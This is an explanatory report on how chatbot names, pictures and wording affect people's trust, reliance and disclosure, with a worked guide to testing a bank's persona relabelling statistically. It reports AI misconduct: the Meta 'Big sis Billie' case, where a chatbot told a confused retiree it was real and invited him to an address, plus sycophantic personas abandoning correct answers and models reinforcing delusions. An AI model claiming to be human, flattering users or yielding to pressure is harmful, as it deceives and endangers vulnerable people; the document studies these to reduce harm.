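Real displays can produce the pattern in the "Face" row. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two separate assessments. Showing the separate assessments made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to detect. When the assessments agreed, people who could see this followed the advice more often, although the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments conflicted, seeing the conflict made no difference.

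That experiment changed the information on the screen but not the AI's persona. Experiments that change only a name or a picture and then count how much wrong advice people follow are hard to find. The robo-adviser studies measured whether people would use a recommendation, not whether the name "Charles" made them worse at spotting a bad one. Researchers who study overreliance more often change the AI's output. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments that added explanations, disclaimers, expressions of uncertainty or politeness.

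The closest study to a test of personas instead changed how people thought about language models in general. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of about five minutes that described the models as machines, tools or companions. A follow-up experiment with 604 people measured how much they relied on a model's answers to factual questions. The companion video made people more likely to think that language models have capacities such as intentions and memory. The machine video didn't change those beliefs, but it made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. If they still relied on sound answers as much, their reliance became more appropriate. But a video about how a model produces text is a far stronger intervention than replacing a photograph with a plain icon.

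The evidence on first-person wording is mostly about trust. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), which collects attempts to make AI text less humanlike, cites a study's finding that the word "I" raised trust in some contexts, and its warning of harm if the text was inaccurate. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) looked at how much people reported relying on assistants that wrote in standard American English, African American English or queer slang. Their reliance had little or no correlation with their general tendency to see human qualities in things.

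Reani and colleagues also asked people how risky it would be to follow their financial chatbot's advice. People with little financial knowledge who found the chatbot more human had more confidence in its competence and judged the advice less risky. People with more financial knowledge judged the advice riskier if they found the chatbot more human. Perceived risk is closer to behaviour than trust is, but it isn't a measure of how many mistakes people make.

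#### An adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) that people can follow bad advice at a high rate even without the influence of a persona. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers instructed the AI to argue for the correct one always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group.

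When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a previously helpful AI persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and a previously unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the one that had always been right 38 per cent. The researchers treat these two as equally persuasive. Participants' reliance started high, rather than growing as they learned to trust the helpful AI, and fell only when they saw evidence of errors.

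The questions were deliberately hard, and people in a preliminary test got only 47 per cent of them right, about what they would get by guessing. Participants therefore had little knowledge of their own to check the AI's arguments against. Many bank customers are in the same position, and someone who gets poor advice about a pension may not find out for 20 years. Prompt feedback on errors would probably protect these customers better than a less trustworthy-looking icon, but for many kinds of advice nobody can provide it.

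### When trust and behaviour diverge

Trust can also rise without any change in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI or another person, or received no advice. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. One reason may be that the AI and human advisers suggested almost the same amounts (£36.70 and £35.90 on average), so trusting one more than the other would make little difference to the donation. This doesn't explain why people with no adviser also gave similar amounts, which suggests that neither kind of adviser had much influence.

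It is more worrying for an operator when trust and accuracy move in opposite directions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas that differed only in the system prompt. The baseline had no persona instructions, the "objective" persona put accuracy ahead of agreement, a softly flattering one was supportive but could still criticise, and a strongly flattering one put agreement first. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective persona was accurate 81.9 per cent of the time, the baseline 59.6 per cent and the strongly flattering persona 8.7 per cent.

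Participants who discussed policy questions or drafted emails with these personas rated the objective one less trustworthy than the baseline. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The persona did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions or the quality of their final emails, but with about 50 people per persona in each study, moderate differences could have gone unnoticed. An operator choosing between the objective persona and the baseline on trust scores alone would have picked the baseline, which gave in more often.

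### What people tell a chatbot

A persona can expose people to harm even if they ignore its advice, because it may affect what they reveal. A customer who tells Dr. Emma about a gambling problem has given the bank that information, even if the advice was good.

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues with 22 adults. Each participant discussed health, work, social life and personal goals with two identical scripted chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. People wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots. They did not rate Sam as significantly more trustworthy, and they found D12 slightly friendlier.

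Hardly anyone was fooled, so Laban attributes the result to the framing. Behaviour may have changed while stated trust did not, but the study is too small to show that. With 22 people each trying both versions, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a smaller change in trust. Participants who met both chatbots could also guess what the researchers were comparing, and may have answered Sam more fully because they thought they were supposed to. The longer answers to Sam were not necessarily more intimate, and the answers to D12 were more emotional. The researchers also changed the name and the claim to be human together, so the result doesn't show what the name "Sam" alone would do.

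Other evidence casts doubt on how general the effect is. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) cites a 2025 study that, according to its title, found that people disclose personal information to AI and humans equivalently. Some researchers expect the opposite of the Sam result. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher quoted in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, argues that users open up to a chatbot because it is a machine and won't judge or tease them. Both could be true for different topics. People might make more small talk about work with a chatbot that has a human name, but find it easier to tell an obvious machine about a debt.

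### "Big sis Billie"

In 2025 a man died after setting out to meet an AI persona whose name and picture Meta had already changed. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that the company launched "Billie" in the autumn of 2023 with the face of Kendall Jenner, a model and television personality. Billie was one of 28 AI characters, which Meta deleted in less than a year. Meta kept a variant called "Big sis Billie" on Facebook Messenger, but replaced Jenner's face with a stylised picture of another dark-haired woman. The variant still introduced itself in exactly the same words, as "your older sister and confidante".

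Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had had a stroke some years before he began messaging Billie, a Meta chatbot, and had recently started having bouts of confusion. His first message was the letter "T", apparently a typing error. The chatbot's replies became romantic, and he wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. When he repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, the chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It also suggested meeting and gave him a street address in New York and a door code. On 25 March 2025, he was hurrying in the dark to catch a train when he fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

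Some of the misleading cues were in the interface. A notice that AI generated the messages appeared at the top of the chat, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, stayed beside her picture, with "AI" in smaller type under her name. Alison Lee, a former Meta researcher, told Horwitz that placing chatbots among people's private messages makes them seem even more human.

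The invitation, the address and the claim to be real were all in the chatbot's text. Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, which run to more than 200 pages, did not bar them from telling users they were real people or suggesting meetings. Wongbandue's daughter Julie thought he probably would not have believed there was a woman in New York if the chatbot had not said it was real. Nobody can test that, or tell from a single case how much the picture and the check mark contributed. But a dangerous conversation was still possible after the celebrity's face was replaced. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie was still flirting and suggesting a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

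### Looks compared with conversation

Experiments are consistent with the Billie case, though none of those below randomly varies both a companion's picture and its conversation. They show that conversation alone can create attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) steered an AI to seek a closer relationship with its users. This increased every measure of attachment: how sad people felt when the week's conversation ended, how well they felt understood, how much they relied on the AI between sessions and how comfortable they were sharing personal information. Attachment increased even as the AI became less enjoyable to talk to over time. People were fairly comfortable sharing personal information in every condition, with an average of 68.2, compared with 41.9 to 49.5 for the other measures.

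A chatbot's manner also predicts how much people trust it. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied the warmth, competence and empathy of chatbots in more than 2,000 conversations with 115 people. Warmth and signs that the chatbot understood the user's perspective predicted more trust, and the effects were larger for personal subjects such as relationship advice.

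#### Flattery and friendliness

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers the most useful comparison, between what a reply concludes and how friendly it sounds. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a personal conflict, in the position of someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI's reply that either took their side or said they were at fault, written either in a machine-like style or in the style of a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you". In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that supported or criticised them.

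The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after a supportive reply than after a critical one, on scales of about seven points.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |
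| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The friendly style did not affect people's judgement of who was right or their willingness to make amends. It did raise trust in the AI's morals by 0.41 points, apparently only when the reply was critical. Flattery also raised trust, but it made people less willing to repair a relationship. Trust scores alone are therefore not enough to tell whether an increase in trust is harmful.

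The figures for flattery probably overstate the effect of an ordinary chatbot, because the study compared the flattering AI with one that actively condemned the user. A reply that asked about the other person's side would presumably fall somewhere in between. Participants also rated only their intentions, and the study didn't count actual apologies. However, the result has held up in further work. The version of the study published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 people. The study varied friendliness through wording, so a cartoon face or a first name might have a different effect. But wording has generally done more than names and pictures to make chatbots seem human, so a name alone is unlikely to have an effect that the friendly style did not.

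Jones and colleagues also separate the effect of a source from the effect of the conversation with it. In one of their experiments, some participants saw only a line stating which answer was correct according to the AI assistant, while others could discuss the question with it. Both groups knew that the advice came from an AI, but the discussion was substantially more persuasive. In the conversations, flattering the participant was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. People who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking hard resisted persuasion best.

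Chen and colleagues cite several experiments in which people relied less on an AI when it expressed uncertainty. This is an improvement only if people rely less on wrong answers in particular, and the research reviewed by Mishra and colleagues is mixed on whether they do. Inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on incorrect answers, but a second opinion that disagreed with the AI reduced reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. A bank that adds "I may be wrong about this" to every reply should expect customers to rely less on all the answers, because an identical warning on each one doesn't help them identify the wrong ones.

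### Do reminders that it is an AI help?

Lawmakers have mostly responded to humanlike chatbots by requiring operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI. New York requires companion chatbots to remind users of this at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI.

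*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a label on 1,500 British adults in the week before the European rule took effect. Participants talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them of one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, and another saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner during it. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The server received no information about which group a person was in, so only the interface differed between groups.

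On a 100-point scale, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with one. A further test ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group already knew that they were talking to an AI. When the card also revealed the chatbot's purpose and instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

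Halving persuasion does not necessarily halve harm. The researchers told the chatbot to argue with facts and evidence, so some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. The disclosure may also have led participants to dismiss sound arguments as well as weak ones. The effect might fade as people get used to such notices, and it depends on the operator being honest about its purpose. Still, this is good evidence that an interface change can affect users when it tells them something they don't already know.

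Reminders could also backfire. In an opinion paper published in February 2026, Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius argue that people who form attachments to chatbots generally know they aren't talking to a human and become attached anyway. Laestadius told UW-Milwaukee that reminding isolated people that their only source of support isn't human could make them feel even more alone. The two researchers fear that in extreme cases such reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and they mention a young person whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. They present no experiment measuring how often reminders cause these harms, and they call for research on when to send reminders and when to withhold them.

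Unlike the people in these studies, Wongbandue was confused and kept asking whether Billie was real. A clear answer would have given him information he lacked. The notice at the top of his chat was accurate, but it had scrolled out of sight by the time he asked, and the newest message on his screen contradicted it.

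## How can one test whether a relabelling worked?

The hypothetical bank can test its relabelling by running the old and new versions at the same time and randomly assigning customers to them. Comparing complaints before and after the change would be easier, but other things may change in the meantime. For example, customers might write more about Christmas debts in January, or the developer might update the model.

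Outsiders may not notice when a model is updated but keeps its name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had one AI play a deluded or conspiracy-minded user in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT models. They compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with an earlier benchmark's August results for a model of the same name. In August, bad behaviour such as reinforcing delusions was about ten times as common as good behaviour such as pushing back. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. Each result covered only 14 opening prompts, but such a large reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. A company that had renamed its GPT-5 chatbot in September could easily have credited the improvement to the new name.

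### Four versions side by side

To separate the effect of the interface from that of the prompt, the bank has to test the old and new interfaces with both the old and new prompts. The table shows the share of conversations that contain a harmful answer, using invented numbers.

| | Old prompt ("Dr. Emma") | New prompt ("Account Helper") |
|---|---|---|
| Old interface (human name and photograph) | 4.0% | 2.6% |
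| New interface (new name and plain icon) | 3.4% | 2.0% |

In each row, only the prompt differs, and the new prompt lowers the rate by 1.4 percentage points. In each column, only the interface differs, and the new interface lowers the rate by 0.6 points. A before-and-after comparison would at best show the total fall from 4.0 to 2.0 per cent, but not how much of it came from the prompt.

The new prompt might also work better with one interface than with the other. If *h* is the harmful rate, with the interface as its first subscript and the prompt as its second, this interaction is

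$$(h_{\text{new,new}} - h_{\text{new,old}}) - (h_{\text{old,new}} - h_{\text{old,old}})$$

The interaction between prompt and interface is zero in the table. It would not be zero if, for example, customers who still saw a doctor's photograph kept asking questions that led the renamed model to return to its old role. With groups of equal size, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many conversations as detecting an equally large effect of the prompt averaged over both interfaces.

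Everything except the label has to stay the same, including the model version, the filters and the documents the chatbot can look up. The bank should remove the leftover "Ask Dr. Emma!" from its help pages before the test. It also has to keep constant how much the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and asked whether it would take more resources or access than its task needed. With reasoning on, it gave the acceptable answer about as often as a model trained only on good advice, but it did so 30 percentage points less often with reasoning off.

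The model never receives the picture, so a test that sends it identical messages only needs to compare the two prompts, along with some controls. When real people write the messages, the bank needs to test all four versions.

### Testing the model

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the bank first has to know how much its results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan measured this by asking each model every question twice and comparing the two sets of answers. For questions about self-interest, the sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A test of that size could easily show a fall from 4 to 2 per cent by chance.

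Asking each question several times makes the average score more precise, but only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half. More repeats can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third depends on which questions the researchers chose. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, since this changes the model's behaviour and can make the average less precise.

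The bank also needs several wordings of each prompt, such as "You are Account Helper" and "Customers know you as Account Helper", with matching versions for Dr. Emma. An effect that appears with only one wording may have little to do with the name.

Two further prompts help to interpret the result. One gives the model a meaningless name, such as "Velmor". If Velmor reduces harmful answers as much as Account Helper does, the benefit probably comes from dropping Dr. Emma. The other gives no persona, which shows whether either name is better than none. Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who found that irrelevant names can lower accuracy, reviewed 21 papers on using personas to improve performance and criticised some for omitting this condition. When the test involves people, the names should not reveal how the assistants differ. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) describes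 an experiment that gave three GPT-4.1 assistants different personalities and named them Titan, Europa and Neptune.

#### Many questions, asked through the real product

A label can have opposite effects on different tasks. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three recent models give four documents a mark out of ten for their writing, changing only the filename. Gemini 4 Argon gave one document 0.24 points more when the filename contained "Chen" instead of "Sergey", and another 0.35 points less. Averaged over all four documents, the difference was only 0.05. The bank should therefore report results for debts, pensions and fees separately, as well as the overall figure.

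Test results also depend on how the text reaches the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave one of Popov's documents 3.56 with a neutral filename and 4.25 with "Claude" in the filename. When Popov sent the same text through Anthropic's own software, the marks were 5.57 and 5.58. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API as on the ChatGPT website, and Lehr and colleagues found that a model's preference for its own name could disappear through the API. The bank should test the complete product its customers use, including its filters and retrieval program.

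A company that relabels an AI should also test it in its customers' languages. Asking a model to answer in English as a native Korean speaker is cheaper than testing in Korean, but the two methods give different advice. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compared them on 600 questions about personal relationships, using eight models and 12 languages other than English. When given native-speaker personas, the models wrote more positively but less concretely, and more often chose to confront the other person.

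#### Graders who cannot see the label

Operators often use another AI to judge which answers are harmful, and the label can bias its judgment. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. They labelled each set as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, and half the labels were false. Sets labelled as the model's own scored about 0.4 points higher on average, regardless of who had chosen them.

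Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel out if they are the same for both versions. A visible label can prevent this, because the grader may be stricter with "Dr. Emma" than with "Account Helper". Software should replace both names with the same neutral word before grading. The grader can still guess which prompt produced a reply if it mentions "my years in practice".

Using human graders instead of an AI would not solve every problem. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two human graders' scores for specific behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and each agreed more closely with the AI grader than with the other person. If the grader is reasonably good, adding questions to the bank may help more than improving the grader, since Kaplan's grader accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability in the comparisons.

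#### Long conversations

An effect in the first reply may not last. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually behaved more as they did without a persona, especially when users asked for practical help such as recipes and travel plans. At first, the personas made models more likely to answer harmful questions and to refuse harmless ones, but the difference on harmful questions shrank as the conversations went on.

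If product personas fade in the same way, a test of single questions will exaggerate a new name's effect in customers' long chats. To measure the fading, the researchers saved each long conversation, cut it off at ten evenly spaced points and added the same test questions at each one. The bank could do this with 20 or 30 saved conversations instead of holding a new one for every question.

Averages over a whole conversation can hide differences in timing. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred simulated users to outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation continued. GPT-5's pattern is probably more useful to someone whose condition is getting worse.

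### How many conversations?

Suppose the bank wants to detect a fall in harmful answers from 4 to 2 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80 per cent chance (the test's power) of detecting the fall if it is real. For a two-sided test, the number of conversations per condition is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

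where *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> are the old and new rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With the bank's numbers,

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.0384 + 0.0196)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

or about 4,560 conversations for all four conditions. The bank would expect about 46 harmful conversations at the old rate and 23 at the new one.

Detecting smaller or rarer effects takes far more conversations. A fall from 4 to 3 per cent takes about 5,300 per condition, and a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent takes about 11,700. A short list of test questions is not enough. Kaplan used 35 harmful requests and could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points.

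The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent. Ten answers to each of 114 questions make 1,140 answers, but they contain less information than answers to 1,140 different questions, because some questions produce harmful answers far more often than others. Miller found that, on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the margin of error was three times as wide once the grouping was taken into account. Narrowing it back to the original width would take nine times as much data. The bank can recover some precision by asking the same questions under both prompts and comparing the answers question by question.

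The model side of such a test can be cheap. Popov collected 10,944 marks for about $36, but each reply was only a number, and full conversations would cost more.

### When the difference is not significant

Suppose the bank runs 1,140 conversations with each prompt and finds 46 harmful ones with the old prompt and 40 with the new. The difference is not statistically significant, which could mean either that the name has no effect worth caring about or that the test was too small to detect one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call it a fundamental misinterpretation to conclude from such a result that there is no effect.

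An equivalence test can tell these apart. The bank first chooses the smallest change that would matter to it, say 1 percentage point in either direction. It then tests separately whether it can rule out a rise of 1 point or more and a fall of 1 point or more. If it can rule out each at the 5 per cent level, it may conclude that any effect is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −1 and +1.

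The bank's result fails this test. The interval for the change in the harmful rate runs from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 0.8. The new prompt may have prevented nearly half of the harmful conversations or made them somewhat more common, so the bank doesn't yet know whether it helped.

With 10,000 conversations per prompt and rates of 4.0 and 3.9 per cent, the interval would run from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 0.4, and the bank could call the prompts equivalent. If both true rates are 4 per cent, the bank needs about 6,600 conversations per prompt for an 80 per cent chance of reaching that conclusion. Showing that a name makes no important difference can therefore take much more data than detecting a large improvement.

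The limits of 1 point are a judgement about harm, not a statistical rule. They might suit wrong answers about fees but would be far too wide for answers that encourage suicide. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends setting the limits in advance, because an operator that sets them after seeing the data can nearly always choose limits that give the result it wants.

### Testing people

To measure the effect on customers, the bank should randomly assign each customer to one of the four versions for the whole test. If it assigned each conversation separately, the same customer could talk to Dr. Emma on Monday and Account Helper on Tuesday. The bank should also count results for every assigned customer, including those who stop using the chatbot. A plain icon might drive away the most anxious customers, and the remaining conversations would then look safer even if nobody had received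 better advice.

The bank has to measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately. Raees and Papangelis point out that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests will do well without being able to recognise its mistakes. One way to do this is to ask people for their own answer, show them the chatbot's advice and then ask for a final answer. The bank cannot ethically plant wrong advice in conversations about real savings, but it could recruit volunteers to make decisions with play money, warn them that some advice will be wrong and explain the errors afterwards.

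People may also respond differently after a few weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 talked to one only once. In the first session, people rated the AIs that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than those that avoided one. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Sadness about conversations ending rose mostly in the final week. A single-session test would therefore have overstated the AIs' appeal and missed the rise in sadness. The researchers changed the AI's manner but not its name, so their results can help decide when to measure the effects of a relabelling but don't show what those effects are.

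A trial can also follow people after they lose access or stop taking part. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment in which people used Replika or played word games for three weeks. Four weeks later, the researchers checked whether they were still using the chatbot or playing the games. The bank could check whether customers who had relied on Dr. Emma were now asking a human adviser or nobody.

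#### Vulnerable users

An average over all customers says little about the few who are at most risk. If 1 in 100 customers is confused or in crisis, a group of 1,140 will contain about 11 of them. Even if the bank sees no serious harm in 1,140 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 0.26 per cent, because at that rate there is still a 5 per cent chance of seeing none:

$$(1 - 0.0026)^{1140} \approx 0.05$$

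In a million conversations, 0.26 per cent would be 2,600 cases.

A trial large enough to count such cases would expose more vulnerable people to a possibly dangerous chatbot. Testing these situations first with simulated users, as Kirgis and colleagues did, and having clinicians review the replies is safer. However, simulated users can behave unrealistically. One in their study said it was in an ambulance and then in hospital, but kept chatting as though nothing had interrupted it. Before real customers take part, the bank should obtain their consent, arrange for staff to monitor the conversations and decide which events would stop the trial.

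### Do the results carry over to another model or prompt?

An operator would like to reuse a test result after changing models or editing the prompt. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether results carry over in this way for personas that resemble survey respondents. They used 57 attributes, including age, gender, occupation, religious belief and tolerance of risk. A prompt might state "You accept moderate risk" and then ask the model to choose between answers A and B. They measured the persona effect as the change in the log odds of answer A when only one attribute changed.

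They measured these effects in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each pair consisted of a base model and the same model after further training. If *x* is a persona effect in the base model, the simplest prediction for the trained model is

$$\hat{y} = g\,x$$

where one multiplier, *g*, strengthens or weakens every effect alike. The alternative is a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of question. Zhou and colleagues fitted both to 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. They scored predictions so that 100 points means a perfect prediction and 0 means doing no better than assuming that personas have no effect.

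Within a model pair, the effects were fairly predictable, with the single multiplier scoring between 62 and 79 points. Separate multipliers added 3.1 points for OLMo-3 and 1.3 for Qwen2.5, but made no reliable difference for the other five pairs under the strictest test. Training strengthened some effects and weakened others. In OLMo-3, it strengthened the effects for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender in all three question types.

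#### From one model to another

Zhou and colleagues then used the multipliers from one pair to predict the effects in another, in 42 combinations. They kept the borrowed pattern but adjusted its overall strength to fit the new pair. The borrowed pattern predicted worse than the new pair's own single multiplier in 40 of the 42 cases, and statistically significantly worse in 29. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but produced no significant gains.

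These results are about the detailed pattern of how training changes persona effects. A rougher comparison, which used the effects in one trained model to predict those in another without any base model, did better, with a median score of 47 points. A test on one model can therefore suggest what to look for in another, but it is a poor substitute for testing the other model.

#### From one wording to another

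Rewording the prompt also made old results less useful. In all six pairs tested, multipliers fitted to the new wording predicted better than the old multipliers did after their strength was adjusted. For three pairs, the old pattern predicted significantly worse than a single multiplier, though it was still somewhat useful for Qwen3. The old results stayed more useful after other changes. When the researchers changed only the worked examples in the prompt, the old pattern still improved predictions in four of the six pairs.

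Operators could easily overlook the problem, because the old and new multipliers looked almost identical, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Most of this similarity came from their shared average. When that average was removed, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

The amount of other text in the prompt also matters. When Zhou and colleagues placed a trait in a long personal profile, its effect in the base models was only 2 to 10 per cent as large as when it stood alone. If chat models behave similarly, testing "You are Account Helper" on its own could greatly overstate the name's effect within the bank's full system prompt.

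#### Retesting after an update

These personas were descriptions such as "a person who accepts moderate risk", not product characters. The models could only choose A or B, whereas a bank's chatbot advises customers in its own words. The models were also small. The study therefore doesn't show how much the effect of "Dr. Emma" would change when a large commercial model is updated, but it gives operators a reason not to assume that the effect will stay the same.

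Some kinds of training seem to disturb persona effects less than others. Three model families were trained first on example answers and later on comparisons between better and worse answers. In these families, a single multiplier described the effect of the later stage much better than that of the earlier one. An operator that rents its model usually doesn't know what kind of training an update involved, so it has to retest.

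A very small retest can be worse than none. With only eight questions per attribute, the old pattern, flexibly adjusted, usually predicted better than one updated with the new answers. With 64 questions per attribute, updating was better in all 12 settings tested. The bank should therefore keep its full set of questions and run it again after each model update or substantial edit to the prompt. Each run has to include the old Dr. Emma prompt, because an update can change the rate of harmful answers under both names, and the effect of the new name is the difference between the two rates.
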